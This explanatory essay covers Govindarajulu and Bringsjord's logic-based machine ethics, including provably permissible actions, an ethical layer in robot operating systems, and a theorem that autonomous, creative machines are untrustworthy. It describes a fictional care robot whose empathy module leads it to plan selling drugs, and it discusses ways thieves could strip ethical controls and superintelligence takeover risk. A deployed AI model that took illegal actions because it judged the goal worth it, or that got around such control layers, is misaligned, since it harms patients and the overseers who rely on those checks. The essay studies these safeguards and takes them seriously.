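# Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's views on ethically correct AGI and superintelligence

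## What does Govindarajulu claim about advanced AI, and why does he distrust it by default?

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu is a logician and artificial intelligence researcher who works on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that behave morally. He has written many papers with the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord on what they call ethically correct machines, which are robots and programs that do only what can be proved permissible under an explicit ethical code chosen by people. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2013 and continued to work there in Bringsjord's laboratory, the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab. He also wrote ShadowProver, a program that searches for proofs about what agents believe, intend and ought to do. The RAIR Lab's undated *Current Members* page lists him among the alumni as a machine learning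 engineer at Meta.

Most of this work concerns hospital robots, military robots and autonomous agents in general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the breadth of human ability, comes up occasionally, and superintelligence, a machine far beyond that, almost never does. The evidence for Govindarajulu's views on both is therefore limited to a few passages, most of them written with Bringsjord, and a 2018 theorem.

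### Deontic logic, theorem provers and formal verification

Deontic logic is the logic of duty. Ordinary logic has symbols for "and", "not" and "if … then"; deontic logic adds one for "it is obligatory that", often written Ob. An act p is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, written Ob(¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden. The simplest system, standard deontic logic, includes the axiom Ob(p) → ¬Ob(¬p), which means that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

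A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a statement from a list of premises. Researchers outside Rensselaer have also applied provers to ethical codes. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015), researchers at the University of Koblenz-Landau wrote such codes in standard deontic logic and used a fast prover called Hyper to prove properties of them.

Proofs about duties and beliefs are hard to automate, though. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two older methods. One treats "knows" or "ought" as an ordinary relation, like "is taller than", which is fast but soon produces contradictions. For example, because the morning star is the evening star, such a program may swap the names inside a belief and wrongly conclude that an ancient astronomer knew they were the same. The other method writes all the rules of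 the richer logic in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", which is accurate but very slow. ShadowProver applies the rules for belief and duty, then replaces each formula containing a belief or duty operator with a simplified first-order stand-in, its "shadow", and passes everything to an ordinary prover. It repeats these steps until it proves the goal or has nothing left to try. The reference list of *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) credits the program to Govindarajulu alone.

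Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on all inputs, whereas testing checks only some of them. It was the subject of Govindarajulu's dissertation, *Uncomputable Games*. Very few people can do this work, so the US defence research agency DARPA paid for computer games in which lay players would unknowingly help to write specifications. Govindarajulu designed games in which playing amounts to finding a proof that the program meets its specification, which he and Bringsjord call the harder half of the job.

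### The proposal of 2006

The demand for provably ethical robots predates Govindarajulu's work on it. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how anyone could know in advance that robots in hospitals and on battlefields would behave well. They were replying to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had predicted in 2000 that AI would yield machines with great power and no morals. They insisted that robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". In the journal version, Bringsjord and colleagues call themselves optimists and say they think logic can preclude "doomsday scenarios" of robots taking over the world.

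In this method, people first choose an ethical code, which can be utilitarian, Kantian or a blend, with no stated preference among them. Logicians translate the code into formulas. They add a second set of formulas for general truths about time, events and actions, and a third for the particular place, such as the floor plan of a hospital. The robot may act only if a prover can derive from all three sets that the action is at least permissible. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, as far as conflicts between duties allow. If the prover cannot settle a case, the robot stops and people take over the reasoning.

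Their worked example has two robots on a night shift in intensive care. Robot R1 could switch off one patient's life support to get organs for five other people. R2 could delay another patient's costly painkiller to save the hospital money. The robots could be given any of four ethical codes. Under the harsh code J, R1 ought to switch off the life support; J\* extends J, so that R2 ought to delay the drug as well. Under the milder code O, R2 ought not to delay the drug; O\* extends O, so that R1 ought to keep the life support running. The prover checks whether each code implies that both patients receive proper care, and only O\* does. Code O fails because it has no rule about life support, so nobody can prove that R1 will keep it running.

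That yes also assumes that a robot under a sufficiently stringent obligation does what it ought to do, a premise the paper calls natural. But no logic makes a physical robot obey. The example usefully shows that a code has the right consequences if the machine follows it, but it assumes that the hard engineering needed to make the machine follow it has been done.

Bringsjord and colleagues favor logic partly because moral philosophers already argue in declarative sentences and computer science itself grew out of logic. Their main reason is trust. A program can pass every test and still fail the next time, and a proof does not have that weakness. But a proof is only as good as its premises, and it can still be valid when it relies on a wrong floor plan or a bad ethical code.

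They also acknowledge some difficulties. Robots will work alongside people who break the rules, and standard deontic logic handles such violations badly, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Suppose that Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation, Ob(s). It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to, Ob(s → t). If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will, ¬s → Ob(¬t). And he does not perform it, ¬s. The first two premises yield Ob(t) and the last two yield Ob(¬t), but the axiom above forbids having both, so an ordinary situation produces a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way beside a negligent surgeon could "prove" any action permissible. Richer deontic logics avoid this problem, and the authors were then trying to mechanize them.

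Speed was a second worry, but they guessed that a robot would need no more than four million formulas and thought provers could handle that many. The last limit is one of principle, because the method needs an ethical code that people can state in plain language. Where people cannot state one, the authors advised against building robots for life-or-death roles.

### What Govindarajulu added

The hospital example is weakest in its assumption of obedience, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) took up in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. They wrote that ethical control of robots and future AIs will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into the operating system, the software beneath all the applications. A thief who steals a military robot can discard a moral program that sits above that level. They also wanted work on formally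 verifying this ethical layer to start as soon as possible, though they conceded that adding it would make verification even harder.

The thesis that only verified logic can make a superintelligence trustworthy is an interpretation of Govindarajulu's work. He does not state it in any of these texts, and some of the wording counts against it. In the abstract of the 2015 chapter, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow in a parenthesis that any other class of systems for mechanizing moral or legal principles might serve in place of deontic logic, though they later treat a sufficiently expressive formal logic as essential to the layer. The 2006 authors expressly declined to claim that an approach without logic must fail, though they could not see one that would succeed. The closest statement to the thesis is on an unsigned RAIR Lab web page, which describes highly expressive knowledge and reasoning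 as the minimum for preventing moral mistakes by robots. That makes them a necessary condition for robots, but the passage does not mention superintelligence.

The aim later widened from machines that restrain themselves to machines that also restrain people. In the first simulation of *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), which runs on ShadowProver, an AI blocks a person's pivotal action because it is impermissible under a background ethical theory. The theory is again assumed.

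### AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity

The Singularity is the supposed moment when machines pass human intelligence and then rapidly make themselves smarter, beyond anything we can follow. Govindarajulu's plainest remark on it is in the story that opens the 2015 chapter. The story is set in 2084, when humanoid robots and near-human AIs for particular domains are commonplace, but only "fideistic holdouts", people going on faith, still expect the Singularity. Govindarajulu put his name to this dismissal, but the argument behind it comes from a 2013 paper by Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Bello, cited in a footnote, which he did not co-write. His name is also absent from Bringsjord's other essays on the Singularity in the RAIR Lab's *Publication List*.

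He and Bringsjord are more careful in *Artificial Intelligence*, their 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They set out the mathematician I. J. Good's argument as the philosopher David Chalmers formulated it in 2010. Humans will create AI at their own level, this AI will create a better one, AI⁺, and AI⁺ will create AI⁺⁺, a superintelligence. The argument seems valid to them, but they take no position on its premises. They object that nobody has explained rigorously what it means for one class of machines to create a more powerful class. They add that, in the theory of computation, a machine at one level cannot create a machine at a higher one. For example, a linear-bounded automaton, whose memory is limited by the size of its input, cannot create a Turing machine, whose memory is unlimited.

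This barely weakens Good's argument, because those levels classify machines by which problems they can solve in principle. A superintelligence could be at the same level as an office computer and still outperform everyone at science or strategy.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu agree with Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such a machine might acquire resources without limit and drive humanity extinct in the process. The philosopher John Searle replied that there was nothing to fear, because a machine without consciousness cannot be malicious. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu find this reply astonishing. They argue that AI engineers build machines that map what they sense to what they do, so a machine can "decide" to kill, and then kill, without any inner desire. If an AI can play chess and *Jeopardy!*, they write,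 "it can certainly play the game of war." They think the weakest premise in Bostrom's argument is that superintelligence will arrive at all.

They expected progress to be slower than most people thought, and wrote that AI had produced nothing to indicate that general intelligence would come. For example, they noted that neither AlphaGo nor Watson, the champion programs at Go and *Jeopardy!*, could read the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it. Language models now routinely do that sort of thing, so this part of the entry has dated badly, though the reply to Searle has not.

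Some of Govindarajulu's later work has AGI as a research goal, judging by the titles. *PERI.2 Goes to PreSchool and Beyond, in Search of AGI*, by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, comes from the 2022 AGI conference in Seattle. The bibliography page *Naveen Sundar G* also lists a 2023 work on a "cognitive meta-architecture" for modelling "AGI-level minds". No statement by Govindarajulu on language models from 2023 to 2026 was found.

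### The theorem of 2018

Govindarajulu defends his distrust most fully in a chapter with Bringsjord, dated to 2018 by the RAIR Lab, in which they ask whether autonomous and creative machines are intrinsically untrustworthy. They start from the psychologist Dan Ariely's argument that humans are such practised storytellers that they lie readily and then talk themselves into feeling honest. They propose that, similarly, an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy from the viewpoint of a rational, fully informed observer. The theorem is a formal version of this claim, and nearly everything in it depends on how its terms are defined.

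The observer is an idealization they borrow from moral philosophy. At every moment it knows what every lesser agent believes, knows, desires and intends, along with everything that follows from what it knows directly. Its one limit is that it cannot solve problems that no computer can solve in general.

A machine is creative, in the sense used here, if it surprises the agents around it with an action that departs from what they know, believe, desire and expect. Govindarajulu and his co-authors call this theory-of-mind creativity, because having a theory of mind means having beliefs about what others believe.

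Autonomy is the strange one. The authors grant that nobody has a good formal definition, and use what they call a "trick" from the theory of computation. An action is autonomous under four suppositions:

1. The agent performs it if and only if it yields the agent the most utility into the future.
2. The utilities of the competing actions follow deductively from some formal theory.
3. The question of what follows is of the same kind as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's request for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given formula is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists.
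4. Only an oracle can therefore answer it, an imaginary device that settles questions no computer can.

A client wants to reach a goal, tells the machine so, and asks it to contribute an action, and the machine agrees. Govindarajulu and his coauthors adopt a standard condition for trust, under which the client trusts the machine with that action only if the client believes that the machine wants to help reach the goal and wants to perform the action for the goal's sake. A client who lacks this belief therefore doesn't trust the machine, which in their usage means that the client finds it untrustworthy.

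Another principle extends the client's lack of trust to the observer. A rational observer will also find the machine untrustworthy if they know that it is no more likely than not to have both desires, know that the client would not trust it without believing it has them, and have no other rational basis for trusting it.

The proof is short. The machine knows the client believes its contribution will succeed. Because the machine is creative, it may want to surprise the client on that point. It is also autonomous, so it will do whatever the oracle determines, and trying to predict whether it will surprise the client is fruitless. By the transfer principle, the ideal observer finds the machine untrustworthy.

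Three small simulations accompany the theorem, set in Blocks World, a toy setting that AI researchers have used for decades. Block 2 sits on block 1. One agent wants block 3 there instead, and asks a second agent to remove block 2. In the first run, the second agent is not autonomous. It acts whenever its controller asks, provided it believes that the controller wants the goal and that the action is necessary. ShadowProver can prove that it will act, so the observer trusts it. The second run removes only the information that the agent believes the action is necessary. ShadowProver can then no longer prove that the agent will act, so the observer does not trust it. The third run follows the theorem more closely: if there is no action for which the system can prove both that the first agent expects it of the second and that the second will perform it, the system cannot trust the second agent.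 ShadowProver completed all three runs in about 30 seconds on a 2011 MacBook Pro.

The second run shows most clearly what distrust by default means in Govindarajulu's work. The observer withholds trust solely because a premise is missing, even though nobody has made the agent wilful or sly and no oracle is involved. The 2006 rule similarly prohibited an action until somebody proved it permissible.

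The theorem shows at most that an observer cannot predict that a machine will behave well, which is much weaker than showing that it tends to do harm. An unpredictable machine might, for example, surprise its client by finishing a job early. Bringsjord and Giancola's slides, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019), connect unpredictability to danger by adding power, and give "powerful plus autonomous plus intelligent" as the formula for a dangerous agent. Govindarajulu is not credited on the slides, but he and Bringsjord had similarly brought in power in 2018, when they called untrustworthiness in powerful machines "a most unsettling prospect".

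The proof also has gaps. Even if nobody can work out what the machine will do, the two possibilities need not be equally likely. The transfer principle applies only when there is "no other rational basis", and ten thousand jobs done well would seem to provide one, though this won't persuade a reader who discounts track records, as the 2006 paper did. A more awkward problem is that trust is defined by what the machine desires now, which the ideal observer knows by stipulation, while the oracle hides only the machine's future action.

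The theorem may not apply to any real AI system, since they all run on computers and no computer contains an oracle. An observer who knew the program and its inputs could in principle run a copy and see what it does. The paper itself notes that the undecidability concerns the arbitrary case, and that ShadowProver solves many particular ones. A more modest version might hold that some programs take too much computation to predict in practice. That sounds right, but it is a matter of degree and depends on the observer's computing power.

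Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call the theorem naive and idiosyncratic, and expect sceptics to find it ad hoc. They offer it as an invitation to others to try the same principle in different formal frameworks. They also say that the theorem applies whatever the form of the underlying AI system, so a logic-based machine that met its definitions would be just as untrustworthy as a neural network that did.

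The preference shows up in a footnote, where they suspect that approaches based exclusively or primarily on deep learning or reinforcement learning would "presumably by their very nature" guarantee untrustworthy agents. Such systems now dominate the field, so this is the closest Govindarajulu comes in these texts to judging today's AI. But it is one hedged sentence without an argument, on a matter they set aside as outside their scope. In the next footnote, they add that mixing emotions into autonomy and creativity would presumably make things more worrying. This seems at odds with the 2015 chapter, where the same two authors call their own approach deficient because it leaves emotions out.

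They expect autonomy and creativity in machines to do a lot of good, even in self-driving cars, so they do not conclude that people should stop building such machines. They want "ethical and legal control" in force while the technology develops. This control would again use the obligation symbol, in binding rules under which no machine may violate human desires in certain circumstances. They do not specify those circumstances.

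## How would an ethical layer in the operating system control a machine?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2015 chapter opens with a story set in 2084, in which a company called Illium Health runs robots that care for dying patients. The robots once had ethical controls based on deontic logic, but these were expensive and did not survive an economic collapse. When Illium finds that its robots' lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives and hurting profits, it buys an add-on, COLT, that simulates deep empathy. The chief robotics officer thinks COLT poses no risk and approves it. One robot then looks after a historian with leukaemia, who has at most three months to live and a six-year-old daughter who will probably end up on the streets. Among his things is a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT classes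 this as the correct action and instructs the robot to do the same.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two ways the operating system could have dealt with COLT. In Future 1, it has a few shallow rules, such as one against firing a loaded gun at somebody, and any further checks are done separately on each module, a program like COLT that adds a function to the robot. Nothing in Future 1 stops the drug plan. In Future 2, the operating system contains an ethical substrate, a layer that must approve every action the robot plans, including actions that arise from modules installed later. COLT's makers then need no expertise in ethics, because the layer checks their product.

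### The requirement, and the argument from removal

The Ethical Substrate Requirement calls for Future 2. Every robot operating system must have an ethical layer between any higher-level program and the robot's sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that act on the world), even if the program has ethical controls of its own. Ideally, the layer would also certify that adding, deleting or updating a module doesn't violate any of a minimal set of ethical conditions. The inspiration came partly from ordinary computer security, where some protections apply to all applications, and partly from recent success in formally verifying an operating system's kernel, the core that controls everything else.

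A command from any module would have to pass through this layer to reach the motors. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want the layer at a low level so that it is hard to remove. Besides the stolen military robot, they give the example of speed limiters in cars. Owners can find instructions online for disabling many of these, and the car drives just as well afterwards. People would have a far stronger motive to remove the ethical layer from a weapon.

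The car example suggests that a good test of a control is whether the machine stops working without it. An operating-system layer doesn't automatically pass this test. A skilled thief could wipe the robot and install a different operating system, as people do with phones and laptops, unless the hardware blocks unapproved software. The 2015 chapter rules out only "trivial re-engineering" in Future 2. A formal definition in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides goes further and makes the substrate a part of the robot that nobody can remove or modify, but this is a stipulation that engineers would still have to meet. The argument therefore gives a good reason to put the ethical layer in the operating system rather than in an application, but it doesn't show that the operating system is a low enough level.

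### The care robot, line by line

The chapter then turns a version of the COLT story into a small logic problem. Each module's label contains three lists, of the states the module treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a knowledge base of statements about what the module can do and what it has found out. How the module works inside does not matter, and the authors write that it could use neural networks or throw darts at a wall. The robot also has its own knowledge base and, in Future 2, its own three lists.

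This robot has two modules, COLT and an information gatherer called GEN, and its patient is poor. These are the premises:

| Where it is stored | Formula | In English |
|---|---|---|
| COLT, obligatory | Ob(take-care-of-needs) | The robot ought to meet the patient's needs. |
| GEN | needs-money | The patient needs money. |
| GEN | ¬other-legal-activity | The robot has no legal way to earn any. |
| Robot's knowledge base | take-care-of-needs | The robot meets the patient's needs. |
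| Robot's knowledge base | (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) → give-money | If it meets the needs of a patient who needs money, it gives money. |
| Robot's knowledge base | give-money → have-money | To give money, it must have money. |
| Robot's knowledge base | have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | If it has money, it sold drugs or did something legal. |
| Robot's knowledge base | sell-drug → illegal-act | Selling drugs is an illegal act. |
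| Robot's forbidden list | illegal-act | Illegal acts are forbidden. |

In Future 1, each module is checked in combination with only the robot's knowledge base. COLT passes because its check includes no statement that the patient needs money, so the chain of reasoning never starts. The reasoning in GEN's check does lead to an illegal act, but GEN passes too, because it forbids nothing and Future 1 does not consult the robot's own list of forbidden states.

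Future 2 combines the information from all the robot's modules. The robot meets the patient's needs and the patient needs money, so the robot gives the patient money and must therefore have some. It got the money either by selling drugs or by doing something legal. No legal option was available, so it sold drugs, which is illegal and forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the problem to SNARK, an existing theorem prover, which found a contradiction. The example makes the sound engineering point that two modules can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and that testing them separately will not reveal the danger.

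### The assumption that closes the proof

In standard deontic logic, however, the premises as printed do not contradict each other. The chain ends with illegal-act, which means that the robot breaks the law. The ban amounts to Ob(¬illegal-act), which means that the robot ought not to break the law. Both can be true at once, as happens when anyone breaks a rule. A contradiction requires either ¬illegal-act or Ob(illegal-act), and neither follows without a further assumption.

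One candidate is obedience, the assumption that the robot does whatever it ought to do, or Ob(p) → p. The ban then yields ¬illegal-act, and a contradiction follows immediately. The hospital example of 2006 relied on a similar assumption, which was a weakness there. The assumption is more useful here because it lets the layer test whether the plan is compatible with the robot keeping all its rules. A contradiction means that it is not. This reading also explains why "take-care-of-needs" appears both as a plain fact in the robot's knowledge base and as a duty in COLT.

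The other candidate is the rule in standard deontic logic that if p → q is provable, then Ob(p) → Ob(q) is provable as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gloss this as saying that when p "causes" q, an obligation to do p brings an obligation to do q. The duty to meet the patient's needs would then bring a duty to break the law, which conflicts with the ban. But the rule covers only implications that logic alone can prove, and logic alone can't prove that this robot lacks legal work. If someone extended the rule to cover everything in the knowledge bases, "if the robot meets the patient's needs, the patient needs money" would count as provable too, because the patient does need money. It would follow that the patient *ought* to need money, which is absurd.

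Obedience is therefore the much better way to complete the proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call standard deontic logic problematic and use it only as a first approximation. They also admit in a footnote that it may not always be proper to forbid a robot from doing anything illegal.

### Repairing a contradiction

If the contradiction appears while somebody is installing a module, the layer can discard that module. But an older module may have contributed to the contradiction, so the chapter also proposes a repair. The layer finds a minimal set of premises that produce the contradiction, then makes the fewest additions, deletions and other changes that restore consistency. Database researchers use similar methods on inconsistent records. The layer then has to update the working code of every affected module to match the corrected statements.

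The care robot example shows that simply counting changes could give bad results. Deleting the ban on illegal acts would restore consistency, and so would deleting the statement that selling drugs is illegal or the statement that the patient needs money. Each of these takes one change. Giving up the duty to meet the patient's needs takes two, because the duty appears both in COLT and in the robot's knowledge base, and under the obedience assumption either copy is enough to start the reasoning that leads to the plan. A layer that minimized changes would therefore delete the ban before it gave up the duty behind the plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer the count only as one possible definition, and a usable version would have to rank the premises so that bans and known facts were removed last. Applying the changes to the modules is even harder when a module is a neural network, because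 a sentence in the label may not correspond to any one part of the network.

The labels are a weak point even before any repair. If COLT's label omits an obligation that COLT acts on, the joint check will miss it. Under the gray-box requirement, which addresses this problem, a system must reveal at least its intentions and prohibitions before anyone can check its compliance.

### What had been built, and what remained to verify

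The RAIR Lab was developing a system in 2015 that, its designers conceded, did not meet the requirement. The system added four layers of ethical reasoning to DIARC, an existing platform for controlling robots. The first layer, a fast, shallow filter modelled on the framework behind IBM's Watson, decided whether a case deserved deliberate ethical reasoning. If it did, the second layer looked for a similar case that the system had already decided. If that gave no confident answer, a slower third layer reasoned in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), the lab's formal language for events over time and for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. The fourth layer added conditional logic, for statements such as "if Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived".

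DIARC uses these layers only when it classifies a situation as ethically charged, whereas the requirement is that every action and every change of module go through the ethical layer. The historian's case would be a hard test for such a trigger, because helping a poor patient looks kind until somebody works out where the money will come from. The authors thought the arrangement was satisfactory for military use for the time being, but they had no access to the operating systems of hospital or military robots.

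Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also worried about verification. Somebody would have to prove that the ordinary parts of the operating system work as specified, and then prove the same for an ethical layer that reasons in an unusually rich logic. The requirement also implies a proof that no command can reach the motors without passing through the ethical layer. They thought the main obstacle might be the shortage of trained people, and they hoped games such as Govindarajulu's *Catabot Rescue* would help.

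That shortage matters much less now. By late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers such as Lean can check proofs about programs as well as mathematics. This is only indirect evidence about operating systems, because a famous conjecture usually has a short statement that everyone accepts, whereas somebody has to devise an operating system's long specification. The proof can also be long. The seL4 kernel, whose verification in 2009 helped to inspire the ethical substrate, has fewer than 10,000 lines of C code, but its proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Much of that work is laborious rather than deep, so AI should help with it a great deal.

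In their 2015 chapter, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called writing specifications the "easier half" of program verification, but AI may have made it the harder half for an ethical layer. The specifications they had in mind describe code that already exists, while the specification of an ethical layer has to capture what people want a robot to do, and a proof checker cannot verify that it does. Even experts make mistakes when translating between formulas and English. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define an optional state as one that is neither obligatory nor forbidden, then explain the theorem Ob(p) → ¬Ob(¬p) as saying that the negation of an obligatory state is optional. The formula is correct, but the explanation is wrong because the negation is forbidden by their own definition. The mistake is harmless in a chapter, but a similar one in the specification of a care robot could do a lot of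 harm.

### From the 2018 chapter to the Four Steps

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote a longer chapter, "Ethical Operating Systems" (2018), with Atriya Sen, Jean-Claude Paquin and Kevin O'Neill. They still rely on it and on the 2015 chapter for the technical details of their proposal, as they explain in a paper with two other specialists in machine ethics. That paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), sets out each side's position separately. In Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's position, "The Four Steps", people choose an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, automate the reasoning with a prover, build that reasoning into the operating system, and install the whole system in a machine.

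They present the same choice between two futures but now state the benefit more strongly. They write that only the operating-system layer offers any guarantee that the chosen code will remain in force against, for instance, cybercriminals. The doubt about thieves who replace the whole operating system applies here too.

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, objects in the same paper that a machine can reason correctly from badly engineered premises. Her example is a smart home that should turn on the lights so that people can get out at night. If the designers have listed using electricity as a harm and treat it as something the system intends, a correct ethical reasoner that follows the doctrine of double effect will leave the lights off. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes the related point that even a perfect ethical reasoner will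 go wrong if the robot's lower levels misperceive what is in front of it.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept part of this. All four authors agree that most current applications in which a machine's decisions have ethical impact should use a formal approach, and that testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after release are essential for now. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu add that the main ethical theories are, as far as they can tell, pairwise inconsistent. This is a problem for a layer that works by detecting contradictions, because a layer holding two such theories would detect one before the robot had done anything. Vivek Nallur, the paper's lead author, thinks that real cases often involve several principles, so choosing one theory at the start leaves out much of the problem.

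### Can anyone prove what a program will do?

No check of this kind can determine, for every possible module, whether it would ever send a harmful command. For any program, someone could build a module that runs the program to the end and then sends a harmful command. A checker that worked on every module could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever ends, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can do this for all programs.

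But the limit applies to a checker that has to judge anything people give it. An operating system can refuse every module that arrives without a proof of good behaviour, and engineers can write programs with the proof in mind, as the seL4 team did. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention such an approach in a footnote to the 2015 chapter. If programmers recast their programs as proof finders, only the small piece of code that checks the proofs needs verification in the traditional sense. The Four Steps apply the same idea to actions. Each action is the conclusion of a proof or formal argument, and Nallur and colleagues explain that verifying it means checking each inference against the rules the machine may use. Checking a finished proof is mechanical even when finding one is not. The reply therefore works, but it makes the machine less useful, because the machine will sometimes refuse a perfectly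 safe action that lacks a proof.

The 2015 contradiction test fits this reply less well. In standard deontic logic, a program can always determine whether a set of premises is consistent. In richer logics such as DCEC, a prover can confirm a contradiction when it finds one, but no general method can confirm that none exists. If the prover runs out of time, the premises may or may not be consistent. The 2006 rule was safe in this situation because the robot could act only with a proof that the action was permissible. A layer that only checks for contradictions might let the action through, and the 2015 chapter does not specify what should happen. Combining the joint check with the 2006 rule would solve this problem by blocking the action unless it was proved permissible.

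"Guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has a similar structure. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The care robot's knowledge bases, list of forbidden states and theorem prover are small versions of these three parts. The newer programme does not require deontic logic, and it allows probabilistic guarantees. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argued in the same year that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, which is too complex to model and measure in the detail required. His objection is serious for a robot at a bedside, but much weaker against a modest claim about software, such as that no module can send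 the motors a command that bypasses the ethical layer.

### Misuse, and machines without the layer

A working ethical layer would also be dangerous, because the predictions a robot needs to protect people from harm can be used to harm them. Researchers who tested this in three experiments found it easy to turn an ethical robot into a competitive or even aggressive one. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that the task falls to governance backed by legislation. Putting the ethics in the operating system makes such tampering harder for a thief, but it does not stop an owner or a government from choosing a bad code in the first place, since the Four Steps leave that choice to people.

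Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also want the law to eventually allow only formally verifiable AI systems to be able to take a range of "ethically impactful" actions. This would help with careless companies, but criminals and hostile states could still build machines with no ethical layer. They say that a machine built by the Four Steps might be "pulverized" by an unethical one that is more powerful or more intelligent. They consider the threat extreme because they hold that any powerful, autonomous and intelligent artificial agent could destroy all of humanity, even if it is not superhuman.

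Their tentative answer is to build ethical machines of superior power and intelligence to serve as "guardians" of humanity. The proposal is striking because they argued in 2018 that autonomous and creative machines are untrustworthy by default, and a guardian would be both. A mistake in its ethical code or its picture of the world would therefore matter far more than the same mistake in a care robot. They say that the idea needs debate and that they have not yet worked out which ethical theory the guardians should follow.

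## Can a machine prove that its action is ethically permissible?

An ethical layer needs a test to apply to each planned action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give their most detailed one in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The doctrine, which has Catholic roots, allows a harmful action if the harm is neither intended nor the means to the good, and the good outweighs it. For example, a doctor may relieve a dying patient's pain with a drug that might also shorten the patient's life, but may not kill them to end the pain. A machine that applies the doctrine therefore needs a language that can express intentions and duties as well as physical events.

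### A language for beliefs and duties

The DCEC builds on the event calculus, an older system for reasoning about change. Its basic units are fluents, which are conditions that hold at some times and not at others, such as a patient being asleep. The DCEC adds operators for mental states and duties, as in these two formulas:

- K(robot, now, B(nurse, now, Holds(asleep(patient), now))) means "The robot knows now that the nurse believes now that the patient is asleep."
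- O(robot, now, σ, happens(action(robot, wait), now)) means "In situation σ, the robot ought now to wait."

The duty operator O includes the situation in which the duty applies, unlike the operator Ob in standard deontic logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that this blocks the standard contradictions, the best known of which is Chisholm's.

An appendix to the 2017 paper gives a short proof of the contradiction that arises when a program treats "knows" as an ordinary relation. An investigator, a, knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the investigator does not know that Moe is the killer:

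1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe))
3. Moe = owner(knife)

All three lines can be true together. But first-order logic allows swapping equal terms, so lines 1 and 3 yield K(a, Killer(Moe)), which contradicts line 2.

ShadowProver avoids this with its stand-ins, or shadows, which are single letters here. The first-order prover receives P, ¬Q and Moe = owner(knife). P has no parts, so the prover has nothing to swap and finds no contradiction.

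The letters also hide information that some proofs need, so ShadowProver alternates between first-order proving and applying its own rules for belief and duty. Suppose a robot believes that it is in situation σ, and believes that in σ it ought to wait. The first-order prover receives two unrelated letters and can't conclude anything about the robot's goals. ShadowProver then applies its own rules. One rule in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* is that an agent has ψ as a goal if it believes φ and believes that it ought to do ψ when φ holds. ShadowProver adds the new goal to the premises and calls the first-order prover again. The prover now succeeds. To reason about the contents of a belief, ShadowProver runs the same procedure inside that belief.

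The 2019 paper does not prove that this method is sound, meaning that it derives only what the rules allow, or complete, meaning that it derives everything they allow. It leaves both proofs to future work.

### The conditions in words and symbols

In the table below, Γ is the machine's background knowledge, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from it. An action α by agent a at time t starts the fluents in the set α_I and ends those in α_T. The function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment, and H is the last moment that counts. The table slightly simplifies the intention conditions.

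| Condition | Intended test | In English |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) | The action is not provably forbidden. |
| F2 | Γ ⊢ Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_I − Σ μ(f, y) for f in α_T] > γ | The net benefit is above a threshold γ. |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good effect g | The agent intends at least one good effect. |
| F3b | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect b | The agent does not provably intend any bad effect. |
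| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for all bad b and good g | No bad effect is the means to a good one. |

The English version of the doctrine has a fifth, counterfactual condition, that the agent would prefer a situation in which the action was unnecessary. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning that is hard to compute.

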